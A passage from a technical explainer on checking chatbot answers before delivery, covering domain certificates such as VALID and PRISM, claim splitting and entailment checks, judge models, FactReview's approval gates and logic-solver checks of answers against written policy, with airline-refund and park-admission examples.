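Short answers get much weaker certificates. With the same probabilities, an off-topic answer of two tokens has a limit of 2⁴ × 0.01² = 0.0016, or about one in 600. Raising T weakens the certificate less. Allowing ten attempts multiplies the limit by ten, which hardly matters when the limit is 10⁻²⁸, and gives an on-topic question more chances to get an answer through.

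### What VALID costs in good answers

To test a whole subject, the operator needs examples of forbidden answers as well as approved ones, but the forbidden examples don't have to cover everything off-topic. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want a given text and whether it could do harm. Tax-fraud advice meets both criteria and belongs among the forbidden examples, while "The sky is blue" repeated three times can be left out. An operator might also forbid love poems, though they are harmless, because customers who use a health chatbot to write them increase the operator's computing bill.

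If the certificate for every forbidden answer is at most ε, the system has what the researchers call a domain certificate at level ε. They tried VALID on three subjects:

| Approved subject | Generator | Guide's size (parameters) | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Other news topics, plus the texts used for Shakespeare |
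| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General questions and answers |

They set k so that the verifier wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three subjects, 95% of off-topic texts then had certificates below 10⁻¹⁰. The medical guide separated the two groups least clearly, partly because many of its off-topic answers were short.

The medical verifier did better as a plain filter. With k = 5.35, it stopped 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of on-topic ones. A domain certificate is more demanding because its level depends on the forbidden example with the *largest* limit. The operator has to lower k until even that example's limit falls below ε, which also rejects more good answers. At ε = 10⁻⁵, with a single attempt, the verifier wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic texts, mostly because of the guarantee and not because it confused them with off-topic ones.

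Emde and colleagues also measured the loss in accuracy on PubMedQA, a standard set of medical questions. The generator answered 73.4% correctly without a certificate, 66.7% with a certificate at ε = 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰, about a third fewer than without one. The researchers counted a question as correct if the generator picked the right option and the verifier accepted the reference answer, written out in full. They did not run whole conversations. In a live system the generator would write its own answers, and the losses could be larger or smaller.

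### What the certificate covers

VALID's certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, but not the total probability that the customer gets a forbidden answer. The off-topic answer in the worked example had a limit of 0.04 per token. Suppose that at each of its 20 places there are 25 tokens that would keep the text off-topic, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide. There are then 25²⁰ different off-topic answers, each with a limit of 0.04²⁰, and these limits add up to 1. The certificates would therefore permit a system that always answers off-topic, provided that it hardly ever gave the same answer twice.

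Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the limits for all forbidden answers would bound the total, but nobody can list those answers, so they use the limit for the worst single one. Their example of how to choose ε does not clearly separate the two. They suggest that an operator that handles ten requests a second and could tolerate one answer from a set of forbidden examples per year should aim for a level of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any single example would turn up at most 0.3 times a year on average, but a set of 1,000 examples, all at the limit, could turn up 315 times.

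The level ε is also an estimate. The formula gives a proved limit for any given answer, but the operator can only apply it to a finite sample of forbidden answers and take the largest result. A forbidden answer outside the sample may have a higher limit. Although the limits hold even for unexpected prompts, protection against unexpected answers depends on how well the sample represents them.

Leaving the prompt out of G(y) makes the certificate hold for every prompt, but it prevents the guide from using the context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a customer asks how often a tax report is due. The guide would also accept that answer to "How often should I shower?" At the airline, "Yes, within 30 days" might be right for a refund but wrong for a bereavement fare. The researchers suggest training the generator to repeat the question's subject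 in its answer, so that the text the guide scores includes it.

VALID's inventors also expect that a guide will usually fail to distinguish a statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Later researchers tested this by reversing the correct answers to medical questions and having a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID's score ranked a good answer above a bad one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than the inventors expected, though part of the result may come from differences in style. An ordinary small language model with no medical training did slightly better, at 84%.

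The operator also needs the generator's token probabilities to run the test, and some companies that sell access to language models do not provide them.

### PRISM and a guide with wider knowledge

The test with reversed medical answers comes from Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*. They think VALID's weak point is its guide, because a company with a narrow subject has little text to train one on. Their method, PRISM, keeps VALID's acceptance test but builds the guide from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model already trained on general text. Such a model predicts language well but gives fairly high probabilities to text on any subject, so the researchers train it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects, which are easy to collect.

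They tried four ways of training the guide. In the variant called gradient ascent, training minimises

−(average of log G(y) over approved answers) + (average of log G(y) over off-topic answers),

which pushes the probability of medical text up and that of other text down. Another variant replaces the probability altogether. It adds a part to the model that gives each answer a single score, high for medical text and low for the rest, as an ordinary classifier does. The other two variants hold the guide close to the model it started from, and they performed much worse under a certificate.

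| System | Correct at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Correct at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues measured it | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues measured it | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM with gradient ascent | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM with a classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The generator scored 72.5% without a certificate in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the classifier variant lost almost nothing. The gain from gradient ascent is less certain, because that variant scored about twice as high as VALID at 10⁻⁵ in the same test but slightly below the result that Emde and colleagues published for VALID. Zhang and colleagues used the released VALID model and do not explain why it did so much worse for them. They may have used a different sample of off-topic text. The level depends on the worst example in the sample, so adding a single awkward example can force k down and cause many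 good answers to be rejected. If that explains the gap, a domain certificate depends heavily on the examples used to set it.

PRISM's use of off-topic examples makes it partly like a blocklist, so the guide also needs to handle subjects those examples don't cover. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two collections of real conversations not used in training. On one of them, VALID had to reject more than half of the good answers to reach a meaningful certificate, while the two better PRISM variants could reach one while wrongly rejecting fewer than 20%. The researchers also disguised 100 maths problems as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. On F1, a combined measure of detection on which 1 is perfect, VALID scored 0.48 and the classifier variant 1.0. Reversed medical answers were harder to detect, and the classifier variant ranked good answers above bad ones 92% of the time.

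The success of the classifier variant raises a question about what the certificates are worth. The proof of VALID's limit only requires G(y) to be a positive number that doesn't depend on the prompt, so a classifier's score works as well as a probability. But a plain classifier that looks only at the answer already provides a limit that holds for every prompt. If it always blocks a certain text, no prompt can get that text through, so its limit for that text is zero. An operator could therefore obtain an impressive ε by checking that such a classifier blocks every forbidden example in a collection. It matters more whether the classifier also blocks forbidden texts that nobody collected, which the operator has to find out by testing.

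A guide that assigns true probabilities has an advantage over a classifier, which can give a high score to any number of texts. The guide's probabilities add up to at most 1, so it can't give a high value to very many different texts. For long answers, however, the factor 2^(kN), which was already about a trillion in the 20-token example, cancels much of this advantage.

PRISM also does not use the prompt, so "Once a year" remains a problem. Zhang and colleagues leave a certificate that accounts for the prompt to future work.

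### Limits for one prompt, and checks before the answer

VALID covers every prompt for one fixed answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes one prompt and bounds the total probability of all the answers that break a rule. The rule can be any check that a program can run on a finished answer with the same result every time, such as whether the answer contains a private email address. A subject classifier would qualify too.

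BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. It starts from the prompt with nothing written, when the probability of a good answer could be anything from 0 to 1. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished branch, runs the generator once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds those tokens to the tree. When a branch reaches a complete answer, the program checks it against the rule. At any moment,

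- the lower limit is the total probability of the complete answers that passed
- the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers that failed

Suppose the airline runs BEAVER on the question "Can I apply after my trip?" After a few thousand steps, the answers that passed have a total probability of 0.62, those that failed have 0.03, and the remaining 0.35 belongs to unfinished branches. The probability of a passing answer is then between 62% and 97%. If the airline requires at least 99%, it already knows that this prompt is unsafe. Showing that a prompt is *safe* takes much longer, because complete answers with a total probability of 0.99 have to pass. This is even harder when answers are long, because each one can have a tiny probability. In the VALID example, a single answer of 20 tokens had a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

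Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five freely downloadable models for leaked private data, insecure code and abusive language. With the same computing budget, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that draws random answers and calculates a limit from them. The tests did not cover subject area. BEAVER examines a generator before release and does not block answers, and its results apply only to the prompts it was given. The researchers partly make up for this by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection, which gives a statistical estimate for the whole collection.

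| | VALID and PRISM | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | one answer, every prompt | every answer, one prompt |
| Leaves open | the total over all forbidden answers | prompts that nobody tested |
| Use | in the live system | before release |

An operator can also check the request before the model generates an answer. A method called SCOPE rejects requests at this stage, as do the request checks in the railway assistant and in *Persona Guardrail*. This avoids drafting answers that the verifier would discard anyway, and it keeps some attacks from reaching the generator. But a request is only indirect evidence about the answer. A customer who asks about baggage may get a reply that strays into customs law, and an odd question may have a good answer about fares. Request checks can therefore reduce the output verifier's work, but they can't replace the verifier.

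## Checking claims against approved sources

The verifier has to compare each claim with the approved text, because a filter for subject area cannot tell a false promise about refunds from a true one. Some questions about a citation have exact answers, so ordinary code can settle them without a language model. It makes sense to run these checks first, since they take very little compute and give the same result every time.

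### Exact checks on citations

The airline could instruct its generator to attach a record number and a short quotation to every claim. Code can then look up the number in the claim store, search the record for the quotation, and check that the record hasn't expired. The second check would catch a draft that quotes "refundable within 60 days" when the record has 30, and the third would catch a correct quotation from last year's fare rules.

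A draft can pass all three checks and still be wrong. It might quote "Unused tickets are fully refundable within 30 days of purchase" word for word and then promise a refund to a customer with a Saver ticket.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews research papers and uses the same kind of check on their references. The system looks up each reference in scholarly databases. It flags an entry as possibly fabricated if it finds no match, and as incorrect if the authors or year are wrong. It flags retracted papers separately. A missing match is weaker evidence here than at the airline, because no database lists every technical report, whereas the airline's store lists everything the airline has approved.

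Fixed rules do much worse when they only check for warning signs. A rule-based checker called Ancestor, which its developer tested in two simulations in 2026, started each source at 100 points. It deducted points for age, features of the web domain, known problem domains and suspicious content, and rejected any source that fell below a cut-off. In the first simulation, it accepted all 100 genuine citations from governments, journals and similar bodies. The second simulation drew 100 times at random from 50 genuine sources and 50 fabricated or conspiratorial ones, which gave about 48 genuine draws and 52 fabricated. Ancestor rejected none of the genuine draws and 19 of the fabricated ones, so it caught 37% of the fabrications and wrongly approved the other 63%.

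The study is small and artificial, and has not been peer reviewed. The developer wrote the fabricated sources by hand, gave them a different spread of ages from the genuine ones, and aimed the keyword rules at conspicuous misinformation. Real fabrications could be harder to catch.

Ancestor's catch rate was low mostly because it worked as a blocklist. A source kept its points unless a rule counted against it, and the simulated version never checked whether the source existed. An airline that required every citation to match one of its own records would also have stopped the other 33 fabrications, which would have had no match.

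### Splitting the answer and restoring its context

After the citations pass, the verifier splits the answer into claims and restores any context lost in splitting. It then finds the approved passage relevant to each claim, judges whether the passage entails the claim, and combines the results. Each step can introduce an error.

Splitting an answer helps because the unsupported part is often only a few words long. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) analysed RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 examples in which people marked the unsupported parts of generated answers. The median marked part was five tokens long. A verifier that judges the whole answer at once can miss an error that small among the correct statements around it.

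A language model usually splits the output into claims, and it may leave two claims joined. Suppose the output says "You can get a full refund within 30 days, and the money will reach your card within two weeks," and the approved text supports the first half but doesn't cover the second. If the splitter treats the sentence as one claim, the verifier may find support for the refund and approve the two-week timeline too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that this pattern recurred among the claims its system misjudged.

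A splitter can also correct the draft by accident. If the draft reads "Our refunds office is in Toronto, the capital of Canada", the splitter may draw on its own knowledge and write down "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". The verifier then approves the corrected claim, and the customer receives the draft with the mistake still in it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) studied this failure under controlled conditions but did not measure how often it happens in working systems. An exact check helps here too. FactReview stores the source text of each claim and confirms that this text appears in the paper. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instead tell the splitter to copy claims word for word.

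Copying claims word for word makes the next step harder because it also copies the pronouns. For example, in "Standard tickets cost more than Saver tickets. They are refundable within 30 days," the verifier can't check the second sentence until someone replaces "they". If a model replaces it with "Saver tickets" when the answer meant Standard tickets, a correct statement becomes false and the verifier blocks a correct answer.

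Pronouns often make a claim hard to check. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, assembled a test from 14 public collections and had a language model read each statement without its source. They discarded about 42% of the examples because statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" were ambiguous or could not be checked on their own.

A claim can also lose the context needed to check it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a remark about government regulation that John Smith made in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker might find his opinions on regulating AI or healthcare and wrongly conclude that the claim is false. But when *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitting methods, the one that restored the most context also produced claims that were less often entailed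 by the original text.

These errors are fairly rare per claim. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer it came from and 13, or 3.2%, that made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, had problems splitting 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them barely changed the average score. A single error matters more when a verifier blocks an answer over one claim than when it averages scores. If each claim independently has a 3.2% chance of lacking context, an answer with ten claims has a 28% chance of containing at least one such claim.

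### Finding a passage, judging it and combining the results

Suppose the verifier is checking the claim "Saver tickets are refundable within 30 days." The airline's policy includes the sentence "Unused tickets are fully refundable within 30 days of purchase", but the next sentence makes an exception for Saver tickets. If the search returns only the first sentence, the verifier marks the false claim as supported. Some systems create the same risk by shortening their sources. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* cut each source to 400 words to fit a model with a 512-token limit, so it would have missed an exception on the second page.

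Giving the verifier more text does not always help. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 1,913 claims from Japanese answers about misleading social media posts. Scores fell when the checkers had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All four freely downloadable models also scored lower when given the question and the rest of the answer.

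Oukelmoun and colleagues search at several scales in a system called HallDetect. It takes the source whole and also divides it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 passages. A trained entailment model then compares every claim with every passage. This is a small language model that has learned from labelled pairs of texts, and it outputs three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The score of a claim c is

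Score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c),

where each maximum runs over all the passages k. Suppose the first sentence of the policy gives the Saver claim an entailment probability of 0.90 and the second gives it a contradiction probability of 0.95. The score is −0.05, and HallDetect flags the answer. A system that kept only the best supporting passage would have seen 0.90.

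*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the claim with individual sentences. Its conservative rule counts a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. This suits a policy with exceptions. The paper's other rule averages the results from all sentences that aren't neutral, so several general statements could outweigh the one exception that applies.

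Entailment checks tend to go wrong when a claim takes more than one step to derive. For example, "You bought your ticket on 20 September, so you have until 20 October" follows from the 30-day refund rule, but a small entailment model may return "neutral" because no approved sentence mentions 20 October. Code that adds 30 days to the purchase date avoids this error.

Combining the results can hide an error that the earlier steps found. Suppose a draft reads "Your ticket is refundable. You can have your money back. We will refund you in full. The money will arrive within two weeks." Three of its four claims are supported, but those three are the same claim. *MedScore* (2025) notes that when an answer's score is the share of claims that pass, repeated claims can artificially raise or lower it. Repetition has no effect under the rule AWS uses, where the worst claim decides the result.

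### Three kinds of verifier

Besides a trained entailment model, an operator can use a general language model as a judge or a detector that labels individual tokens.

| | Trained entailment model | General model as judge | Token-level detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One passage and one claim | Instructions, sources, and a claim or whole answer | Sources, question and whole answer |
| Output | Three probabilities | A verdict, usually with reasons | A label for each token of the answer |
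| Cost | Low per pair, but many pairs | Highest | Low, but grows with the length of the sources |
| Typical error | Misses support that takes several steps | Flags correct new wording; verdict varies with the judge | Misses short errors and gives no reason |

HallDetect's entailment model has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of memory. Checking an answer with four claims takes up to 124 comparisons, each a single quick pass through the model. A language model judge is slower because it reads the source and then writes out its reasoning token by token.

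vLLM, a project that develops open-source software for running language models, has published figures for its own token-level system. It adds 76 to 162 milliseconds to a request on an ordinary processor, against two to five seconds and one to three cents for GPT-4 as a judge. These are the developers' own numbers, and GPT-4 is an old model to compare with. Long sources also take longer than the headline range, with detection alone needing about 365 milliseconds for a source of 16,000 tokens.

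The detector reads the source, the question and the answer together, so it avoids errors caused by splitting the answer. In vLLM's example, a database lists the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres high and built in 1887–1889, and the detector marks "500 meters" and "1950" in the answer. An entailment model then compares each marked part with the source. It removes the mark if the source entails the text, reports an error if the two conflict, and otherwise labels the text unverifiable.

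On its own, the detector has an F1 score of only 59%. It misses nearly half of the unsupported text, and about a third of what it marks is actually supported. The entailment model can remove those wrong marks, but it checks only what the detector has marked, so the unsupported text the detector misses still reaches the customer.

Different judge models can give different verdicts on the same system's answers. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a support system at Amazon whose answers were graded against replies by human engineers. Three judges from model families other than the generator's found, by majority, that 57 of 1,121 claims contradicted the engineer. A fourth judge, from the generator's own family, found 164. It also marked more claims correct (279 against 245), which is in line with the common concern that models are lenient toward output from their own family. Changing the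 judge may therefore change the error rates considerably, even with the same instructions.

### What recent benchmarks show

MiniCheck, a small checker from 2024, became known for matching GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost. Seo and colleagues later compared it with 12 general models on 1,590 examples. The best of these, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions, scored 88.7 on macro F1, which averages F1 over supported and unsupported claims, while MiniCheck scored 81.2. The two were close on ordinary claims, but o1 led by 75.1 to 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex material. A current model may do better, since o1 dates from 2024.

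The same study shows how fragile such rankings are. The researchers judged 6.7% of their 1,749 original examples mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. When they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the models they ranked. But they re-examined only examples where at least one strong language model disagreed with the human label, so the corrections may favour strong language models.

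One widely used collection of tests, LLM-AggreFact, ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged over eleven datasets. In terms of the wrong approval rate a and the wrong rejection rate r,

balanced accuracy = 1 − (a + r)/2.

A verifier that accepts 10% of unsupported drafts (a) and rejects 30% of supported ones (r) scores 80%, and so does a verifier with those rates swapped. On 10,000 drafts of which 500 are unsupported, the first delivers 50 bad answers and stops 2,850 good ones, while the second delivers 150 bad answers and stops 950 good ones. This difference would matter a great deal to a buyer such as an airline, so the score alone is not enough to choose between them. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test on 495 claims in which a cheaper model and a frontier model were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors. It also cites a checker that came within about 2.9 points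 of a frontier judge at a sixty-fourth of the price.

Whether a small entailment model is good enough seems to depend on how much searching and reasoning it has left to do. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models that scored claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But they gave every verifier a reference known to contain the information it needed. *Peerify* (2026) set a harder task, in which the verifier judged reviewers' claims about research papers and chose among four verdicts. On claims with high agreement, the best language model had a macro F1 of 0.50 and the best ready-made entailment model 0.24. An airline with a store of short, single-statement records is closer to the conditions Chen and colleagues tested, which is another reason to write such records instead of approving forty-page documents.

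A verifier that does well on prose can fail on other material. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) inserted small errors into half of their answers to programming requests. MiniCheck flagged nearly every answer, correct or not, and three other ready-made checkers did little better. Large language models used as judges also marked correct new code as unsupported, apparently because it didn't appear in the sources. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, reached an F1 of 0.66 in locating errors in text from Wikipedia, but only 0.18 in code. The researchers' own detector, a trained model with two billion parameters, scored 0.82 on the Wikipedia text and 0.60 on code, but it had the advantage of having learned from errors inserted in the same way.

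Identifying the type of error in a claim is even harder. The detector's overall F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.59 when it also had to classify each error as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or an invented reference. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggled with fine-grained error types. A verifier may therefore be right to block a claim but wrong about whether the approved text contradicts it, which matters when software uses the verdict to repair the draft.

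### When the source is silent

Masoero's judges found that the engineers' replies did not cover 813 of the 1,121 claims. Of the rest, they found 245 correct and 57 contradicted, and they split three ways on six. The system's accuracy depends almost entirely on how one counts the 813:

| Treatment of silence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts as support | 94.4% |
| Left out | 81.1% |
| Counts as an error | 21.9% |

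Masoero reports the second and third figures and thinks most of the unaddressed claims are probably fine, because the engineers' replies were brief. That is a reasonable way to assess a system afterwards, but a verifier that decides what to deliver must be stricter and never treat a claim as supported just because the certified set doesn't address it. Otherwise, deleting pages from the set would make the verifier approve more answers, and with an empty set it would approve everything.

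Silence can slip through even where the designers meant to exclude it. HallDetect treats a neutral claim as unsupported, and such a claim scores close to zero. The system then combines the scores s₁ to sₙ of an answer's claims into

1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n),

and flags the answer if the result is above 0.5. It also flags any answer in which a single score is zero or less. Suppose one claim has no basis in the source and scores 0.02, while the others score 0.95 each. With four claims the result is 0.64, and HallDetect flags the answer. With ten claims it is 0.35, and the answer passes, because nine good claims have diluted the bad one. Requiring a minimum score for every claim would prevent this, although the operator would then have to choose that minimum.

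When the verifier finds nothing to check a claim against, it should also record why. If the certified set has no entry on how long refunds take, somebody may need to write one. If the entry exists but the search missed it, the search needs fixing. vLLM's system marks a factual answer as unverified when it has no source to check the answer against, so the operator can at least see these cases.

### Lenient, moderate and strict gates

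An operator who wants several checks on each claim needs a rule for when they disagree, and FactReview has one. It checks a paper's claims against earlier literature, derivations, code and experimental design, and sometimes runs the code. It labels each claim Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified. Flawed corresponds roughly to "contradicted" and Unverified to "not covered". Questioned means there is a specific doubt that the paper's authors might be able to resolve.

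Let m be the number of checks that apply to a claim and n the number that find sufficient support. The claim can be Supported only if

- lenient gate: n ≥ 1
- moderate gate: n ≥ 2m/3, rounded up to a whole number
- strict gate: n = m

A claim with m = 0 stays Unverified under all three gates. Otherwise, a claim that nobody could check would pass the moderate and strict gates, since zero out of zero satisfies both formulas. No gate approves a claim if there is an unresolved contradiction or if the evidence concerns a different case.

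Suppose the airline adopts these gates with three checks: an entailment model, a general model as judge, and code that compares dates and numbers. The exact checks on citations aren't counted, because a cited record can exist without supporting the claim, and a lenient gate would pass the claim on that check alone. A customer with an unused Standard ticket asks about a refund, and the generator drafts this reply: "An unused Standard ticket is fully refundable within 30 days of purchase. You bought yours 12 days ago, so it qualifies. You can claim on our website, and the money will reach your card within two weeks."

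All three checks support the first claim. For the second, the judge and the code find support, but the entailment model returns "neutral" because the claim takes two steps to derive. The third contains no dates or numbers, so only two checks apply. According to the approved page, customers can *read* about refunds on the website. The judge wrongly accepts this as support for the third claim, but the entailment model doesn't. The search finds no approved passage for the fourth claim, so no check applies.

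| Claim | m | n | Lenient | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tickets are refundable for 30 days | 3 | 3 | supported | supported | supported |
| This ticket qualifies | 3 | 2 | supported | supported | not covered |
| The customer can claim on the website | 2 | 1 | supported | not covered | not covered |
| The money arrives within two weeks | 0 | 0 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
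| Whole answer (worst claim) | | | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The system holds back the draft under every gate, but for different reasons. If the generator drops the promise about two weeks, the lenient gate delivers the rest, including the mistake about the website. The moderate gate catches that mistake and keeps both correct claims. The strict gate catches it too, but also rejects one of the correct claims. The moderate and strict gates give the same result when only one or two checks apply, so an operator needs at least three applicable checks to benefit from having both.

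Yue and colleagues tested the gates on claims from 300 papers. The moderate gate wrongly approved 6.8% of the claims that annotators had labelled Flawed or Questioned, and it approved 77.6% of the supported ones. The lenient gate raised these figures to 10.4% and 84.7%. If the checks worked equally well at the airline and their errors were independent, an answer with four supported claims would pass in full 36% of the time under the moderate gate and 51% under the lenient one. Fare rules are simpler than research papers, so the airline's pass rates would probably be higher, but each additional claim would still make an answer less likely to pass in full.

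The 6.8% excludes claims that the annotators had labelled Unverified, about a quarter of the total, so it doesn't measure how often FactReview approved a claim that had too little evidence. An allowlist is meant to prevent that error, and an airline would have to measure it separately.

In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and an ordinary program applies the rules that determine the final label. Yue and colleagues also tested having the language model assign the label, using the complete rules and the same evidence and judgements. Wrong approvals rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, while the share of supported claims approved rose only from 77.6% to 80.9%.

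## Checking answers against written rules with a logic solver

FactReview uses a language model to judge the evidence and an ordinary program to assign the label. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks give the program a larger role. Language models translate a company's policy into logical rules and each answer into logical claims, and a solver checks whether the claims follow from the rules. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that there are none. It handles exceptions and arithmetic, such as adding 30 days to a purchase date, that small entailment models tend to miss. But it works only on the translation, so a translation error can lead it to prove a claim that the real policy doesn't support.

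### Turning a policy into rules

The airline's staff would first upload their refund policy. The service splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. If a rule has a formal error, such as a missing bracket, the model gets the error message and tries again. The service then uses embeddings to find variables with similar meanings and merges them, so "days since purchase" on page 2 and "age of the ticket" on page 9 become one variable.

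Most rules have an if-then form. In SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, the rule for Standard tickets might be

`(=> (and (= fareType STANDARD) isUnused (<= daysSincePurchase 30)) fullRefundDue)`

The arrow means "implies", and each operator comes before what it applies to. Every variable also has a description in plain English, which AWS calls the most important factor in translating answers correctly. "Days since purchase" would be a poor description, because customers write things like "two weeks ago". A better one would include an instruction for the translating model to convert weeks into days.

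Staff then vet the rules. An automatic check lists unused variables and rules that contradict each other. Reviewers who don't know SMT-LIB can read the rules as English sentences, which the service produces from fixed templates so that no language model can change the meaning. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the statements in the document that support it.

Reviewers can also test the rules. The solver can generate a scenario, such as a full refund on a Saver ticket for a flight that went ahead, and the reviewer decides whether the policy allows it. If the rules allow something the policy doesn't, the rules need correcting. Or the reviewer can write a customer's question, an answer and the expected result. This test also involves translating the answer, so a failure may come from the rules or the translation.

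Vetting the rules gets much harder as documents grow. When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At one minute per rule, reading the rules once would take more than 24 hours, and the reviewer would still have to consider how they interact.

### Turning an answer into a finding

A customer of the airline might write, "My Standard ticket is unused and I bought it 12 days ago. Can I have my money back?" The generator drafts "Yes, you can have a full refund." Three language models independently translate this exchange into premises P, the facts of the case (the ticket is Standard, unused and was bought 12 days ago), and a conclusion C (a full refund is due).

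The solver compares the translations by meaning, so "at most 30 days" and "not more than 30 days" count as the same. With k translations, the confidence in a claim is

conf(P, C) = (number of translations T for which T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ not-P) / k.

The second condition excludes translations that rule out P, since those would entail P ⇒ C for any C. If two models conclude that a refund is due and the third concludes that it isn't, the service returns two claims, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three models have to agree.

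Finally, the solver compares the claim with the policy's rules, written M. The service returns one of seven findings for each claim, and checks for them in this order:

| Finding | Meaning | Condition | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long to process | over the size limit | A reply with hundreds of fare conditions |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The models disagree about what the text means | confidence below the cut-off | "They are refundable", where "they" could be Saver or Standard tickets |
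| NoTranslations | The rules have no variables for the text | no translation | "The money will arrive within two weeks" |
| Impossible | The facts of the case contradict the rules | M ⊨ not-P | A ticket that is both Saver and Standard |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | M and P ⊨ not-C | "You can have a full refund" for a Saver ticket on a flight that went ahead |
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | M and P ⊨ C | The same reply for an unused Standard ticket bought 12 days ago |
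| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | The same reply when nobody knows the fare type |

Valid corresponds to "supported" and Invalid to "contradicted", while Satisfiable and NoTranslations both correspond to "not covered". To test for Valid, the solver looks for a case in which M and P are true and C is false, and if there is none, C follows from M and P. The check for Impossible has to come before the checks for Invalid and Valid because contradictory premises, like an inconsistent certified set, entail every claim.

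When an answer gets several findings, the overall result is the worst one, but the ranking AWS publishes includes neither NoTranslations nor TooComplex. An airline whose code read only the overall result might deliver an answer that combined a Valid claim about a refund with an untranslated promise about two weeks. Its code should stop any answer with an untranslated claim. The service also ignores text unrelated to the policy, so the airline would still need a subject filter.

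### Can a senior enter the park for $35.40?

An and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented park's admission rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in fives. The discount for anyone who uses them is at most 25%.
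- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that the budget is $35.40. The conclusion is that the visitor cannot enter.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
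| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has six cents to spare with 15 credits. No other number works, because ten credits bring the total to $37.54 and twenty would cover more than half of the admission.

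The solver finds one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't, so the chatbot's conclusion doesn't follow from the rules and the finding is Satisfiable. The solver doesn't find the answer wrong because the premises don't include whether the visitor buys credits. Many people would still call it wrong, since anyone with $35.40 can get in by buying them. The answer isn't approved in either case, and the service returns both scenarios, which are enough to write a better answer.

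An and colleagues used two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, as judges, and both approved the chatbot's answer. Both worked out the price of $35.75 and dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating how much the credits would save. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do the calculation correctly.

The result also depends on what "final expense" means, which only the park can decide. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the park taxed the full $38.125 instead, the visitor would need $35.94 with 15 credits and no number of credits would help, so the chatbot's "No" would be Valid.

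### The ConditionalQA-logic test

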